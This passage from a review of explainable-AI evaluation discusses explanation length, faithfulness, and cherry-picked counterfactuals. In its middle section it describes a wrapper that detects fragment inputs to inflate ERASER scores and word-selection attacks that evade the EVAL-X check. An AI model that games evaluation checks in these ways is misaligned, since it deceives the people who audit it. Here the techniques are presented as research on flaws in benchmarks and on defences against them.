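These experiments also suggest that a short explanation is not a reliable sign of a sound decision. Sufficient subsets were consistently smaller for images the networks misclassified, even though the networks were less confident on those images. Training with a fifth of the pixels dropped at random made the subsets larger. For ResNet20, it also raised accuracy on distorted images from 69.4% to 75.5%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 points.

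### When shorter isn't clearer

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested the assumption that people understand the shortest explanations best. They built a model that selects a set share of a text and used it to shorten 100 film reviews that it had classified correctly. Online workers saw only the selected words and guessed whether the review was positive or negative. Other workers saw random words of the same total length. 110 people took part, and nobody saw the same review twice.

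When people saw 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time with the model's selection and 63% of the time with random words. The model's selection helped more as it got longer. The table gives people's F1 scores for each kind of review.

| Share of text shown | Negative: selected | Negative: random | Positive: selected | Positive: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
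| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Accuracy began to level off at around 40% of the text, whereas earlier studies of the same reviews had mostly selected 10% to 30%. The right proportion is probably different for other texts, and Shen and colleagues don't claim that 40% applies to them. These film reviews are long, so even the selections considered too short averaged about 77 tokens.

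The significance test Shen and colleagues report compares how often people answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right, so the 10% result doesn't show that random words are better. It is safer to conclude that the shortest selections were no more helpful than random text. The task also measures whether people can classify a review from a fragment, which isn't the same as understanding the model.

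Other studies support short explanations. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) showed people explanations of a scheduling decision that cited two, three or four participants' preferences. Most said the shorter explanation was easier to understand, especially when the difference in length was larger, but the study didn't test their understanding. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 study of 100 people in which larger explanations slowed users down and made them less satisfied. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites another study in which the largest group of participants preferred explanations with fewer than 16 concepts, and people were most accurate with at most eight.

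These findings are compatible because the studies measured length differently. Shen and colleagues varied how much of a text people could read, while the other studies varied the number of separate items in an explanation. A reader may want only two reasons but need a full sentence to understand each one. A penalty on word count treats both kinds of length alike.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) cites psychological studies in which people often preferred explanations with more causes. In its example, which is much like the loan model, milk is missing from a shared fridge and one or both of two roommates drank it. If both did, naming one is enough to explain the missing milk, but naming both tells the milk's owner more.

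A more faithful explanation may not help people predict what a model will do. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people line graphs with a highlighted region and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each graph. The highlight overlapped with the region the AI used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but accuracy was no lower at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

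Baer and colleagues built the classifier in their study, so they knew exactly how correct each highlight was, which researchers studying real models can't know. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted the AI's decisions well, and some of those described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Small improvements in a faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to readers.

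A system could withhold explanations that are too poor to help. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained a "rejector" called REX to predict whether an explanation is good enough. If it isn't, the system gives no prediction and leaves the decision to a person. Five people rated each of 1,050 explanations from a model that estimates whether a football shot will score. REX ranked a good explanation above a bad one 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking explanations by the model's confidence did so only 46% of the time, so confident predictions did not tend to have better explanations.

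REX also did better than faithfulness or stability alone in tests with simulated ratings. But in those tests, Stradiotti and colleagues defined a good explanation as one that was faithful, stable and plausible, so no single score could have matched the definition. The football ratings measured only whether people agreed with an explanation. A rejector that learns from such ratings would tend to reject Carter and colleagues' scattered pixels, which is sensible for an ordinary user but would hide useful warnings from a developer unless the system kept a record. The explanations also scored every feature, so the study provides little evidence about how long a subset should be.

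### Higher scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised ERASER scores without changing the explanations. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Their trick relies on the fact that a text with most of its words missing looks different from a normal one. They put a wrapper around a classifier and trained a second model to detect which kind of input has arrived:

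- If it is a full text, the wrapper returns the classifier's usual output.
- If it is only the explanation for a label, the wrapper gives that label a probability of 1.
- If it is the text without the explanation, the wrapper gives that label a probability of 0.

The classifier's performance on full texts stayed the same, with F1 scores of 92.4 on film reviews and 58.4 on BoolQ. The table shows how the explanation scores changed. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so the table converts their figures to the sufficiency gap, where lower is better. Integrated Gradients uses gradients to score words.

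| Dataset | Explanation method | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Film reviews | Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| Film reviews | Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |
| BoolQ | Attention | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 |
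| BoolQ | Integrated Gradients | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |

With the wrapper, random words had higher comprehensiveness than any real explanation method had without it. The paper reports identical figures for random words on both datasets, so one set may have been copied by mistake. Sufficiency changed less on film reviews because the classifier was already 86% confident on the explanations alone, which left little room to improve.

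Comprehensiveness minus the sufficiency gap cannot exceed 1, because comprehensiveness is at most p(x) and the sufficiency gap is at least p(x) − 1. The wrapper raised the average difference from 0.14 to 0.78 on film reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ. Confidence matching would detect this wrapper when p(x) is well below 1, because the wrapper always returns 1 for an explanation. But a wrapper could return the classifier's typical confidence instead.

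Such a wrapper may be unlikely in practice, and it changes the model rather than the explanation. Explanation methods compared on the same ordinary classifier can't use it, so many existing comparisons avoid this problem. The problem can still arise when a method trains the classifier and the explanation together, because training can teach the classifier to treat fragments differently without anyone intending it.

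EVAL-X is meant to catch such problems with a separately trained model, but Hsia and colleagues evaded it too. They selected the words in a review that were most typical, in the training data, of the classifier's predicted label, and used no other information about the classifier. EVAL-X was 61.5% accurate with one word, 83.7% with 10, 89.4% with 20 and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than 10% as detection, so the selections of 10 or more words went undetected.

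In a second attack, they trained four copies of EVAL-X and used them to choose words that would produce the desired label. A single word gave 84.0% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the full method. Someone with access to EVAL-X itself could match the classifier's accuracy exactly with one word.

The first attack is consistent with Puli and colleagues' proof that EVAL-X can rank a leaking explanation above one that doesn't leak. The selected words are typical of the label, whether or not the classifier relied on them. A low EVAL-X score is still good evidence of a problem, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the classifier used the selected words.

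### Choosing the settings afterwards

A lender can cheat without a wrapper by running a legitimate method with many settings and showing the result it likes best. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied this for counterfactuals, which show what would change a decision. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best available by the provider's own criterion.

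In one of their examples, a model refuses a loan to a woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. One explanation is that the model would have approved a man earning €28,000. Another is that it would have approved her if she were a year older, earned €26,000 and had a permanent contract. If the stated rule is to change as few features as possible, the first explanation is chosen because it changes two features rather than three. A lender that wants to avoid mentioning gender can say afterwards that its rule was to minimise total distance. After the features are rescaled, the second explanation has the smaller distance, 1.025 compared with 1.044. The switch looks innocent because both rules are standard.

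Hinns and colleagues then simulated an audit. The provider explained a model's predictions on Adult, the table of personal data, and secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code, the model and all ten random seeds. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, the auditor could see that some explanations weren't the closest available. When it claimed to minimise the number of changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases and evidence of manipulation in only eight of the first 100. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random cases has a 43% chance of finding no evidence, and needs to check about 36 for a 95% chance of finding some.

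Auditors who don't know the seeds have a harder task. In 25 of 100 pairs of runs, the provider's restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted search. The method stops at the first explanation that works, so randomness can outweigh the effect of cheating.

Hinns and colleagues didn't test subset explanations, but the problem probably applies to them too, and may be worse. Anyone can check a counterfactual by giving the changed input to the model. Checking a subset also requires a removal rule, which the provider can choose. A provider with three removal rules, five thresholds and ten random seeds has 150 versions of the same method. Changing the weights adds more versions. For example, a small change in β removed "slow" from the explanation of the four-word review. Some subset searches, however, are exact and have no random seed. For the additive models that Bassan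 and colleagues study, an auditor could compute the smallest subset size independently and check the provider's answer against it.

Hinns and colleagues propose fixing the procedure in advance to limit cherry-picking. Providers would publish their settings, seeds and computing budget, and regulators would agree on standard procedures for fields such as banking. Where randomness is unavoidable, providers would have to use a fixed list of seeds or average over several.

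This would stop a provider from choosing a new criterion for each applicant, and would make any departure from the rules easier to prove. But a provider could still try many procedures on old applications and then commit to the one whose explanations mention postcodes least. Hinns and colleagues similarly acknowledge that reproducing an explanation shows only that it could have come from the stated procedure, not that the provider tried nothing else. A standard set by a regulator is therefore much stronger protection than a promise from the lender, even one made in advance.

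A fixed procedure can still distort explanations. A rule to give the shortest sufficient subset and break ties alphabetically is public, reproducible and free of cherry-picking under Hinns and colleagues' definition. But whenever income and postcode are both low, it would name income and not the postcode. Hinns and colleagues say that frequent ties cast doubt on a procedure. A standard could go further and require lenders to report every subset that ties for first place.
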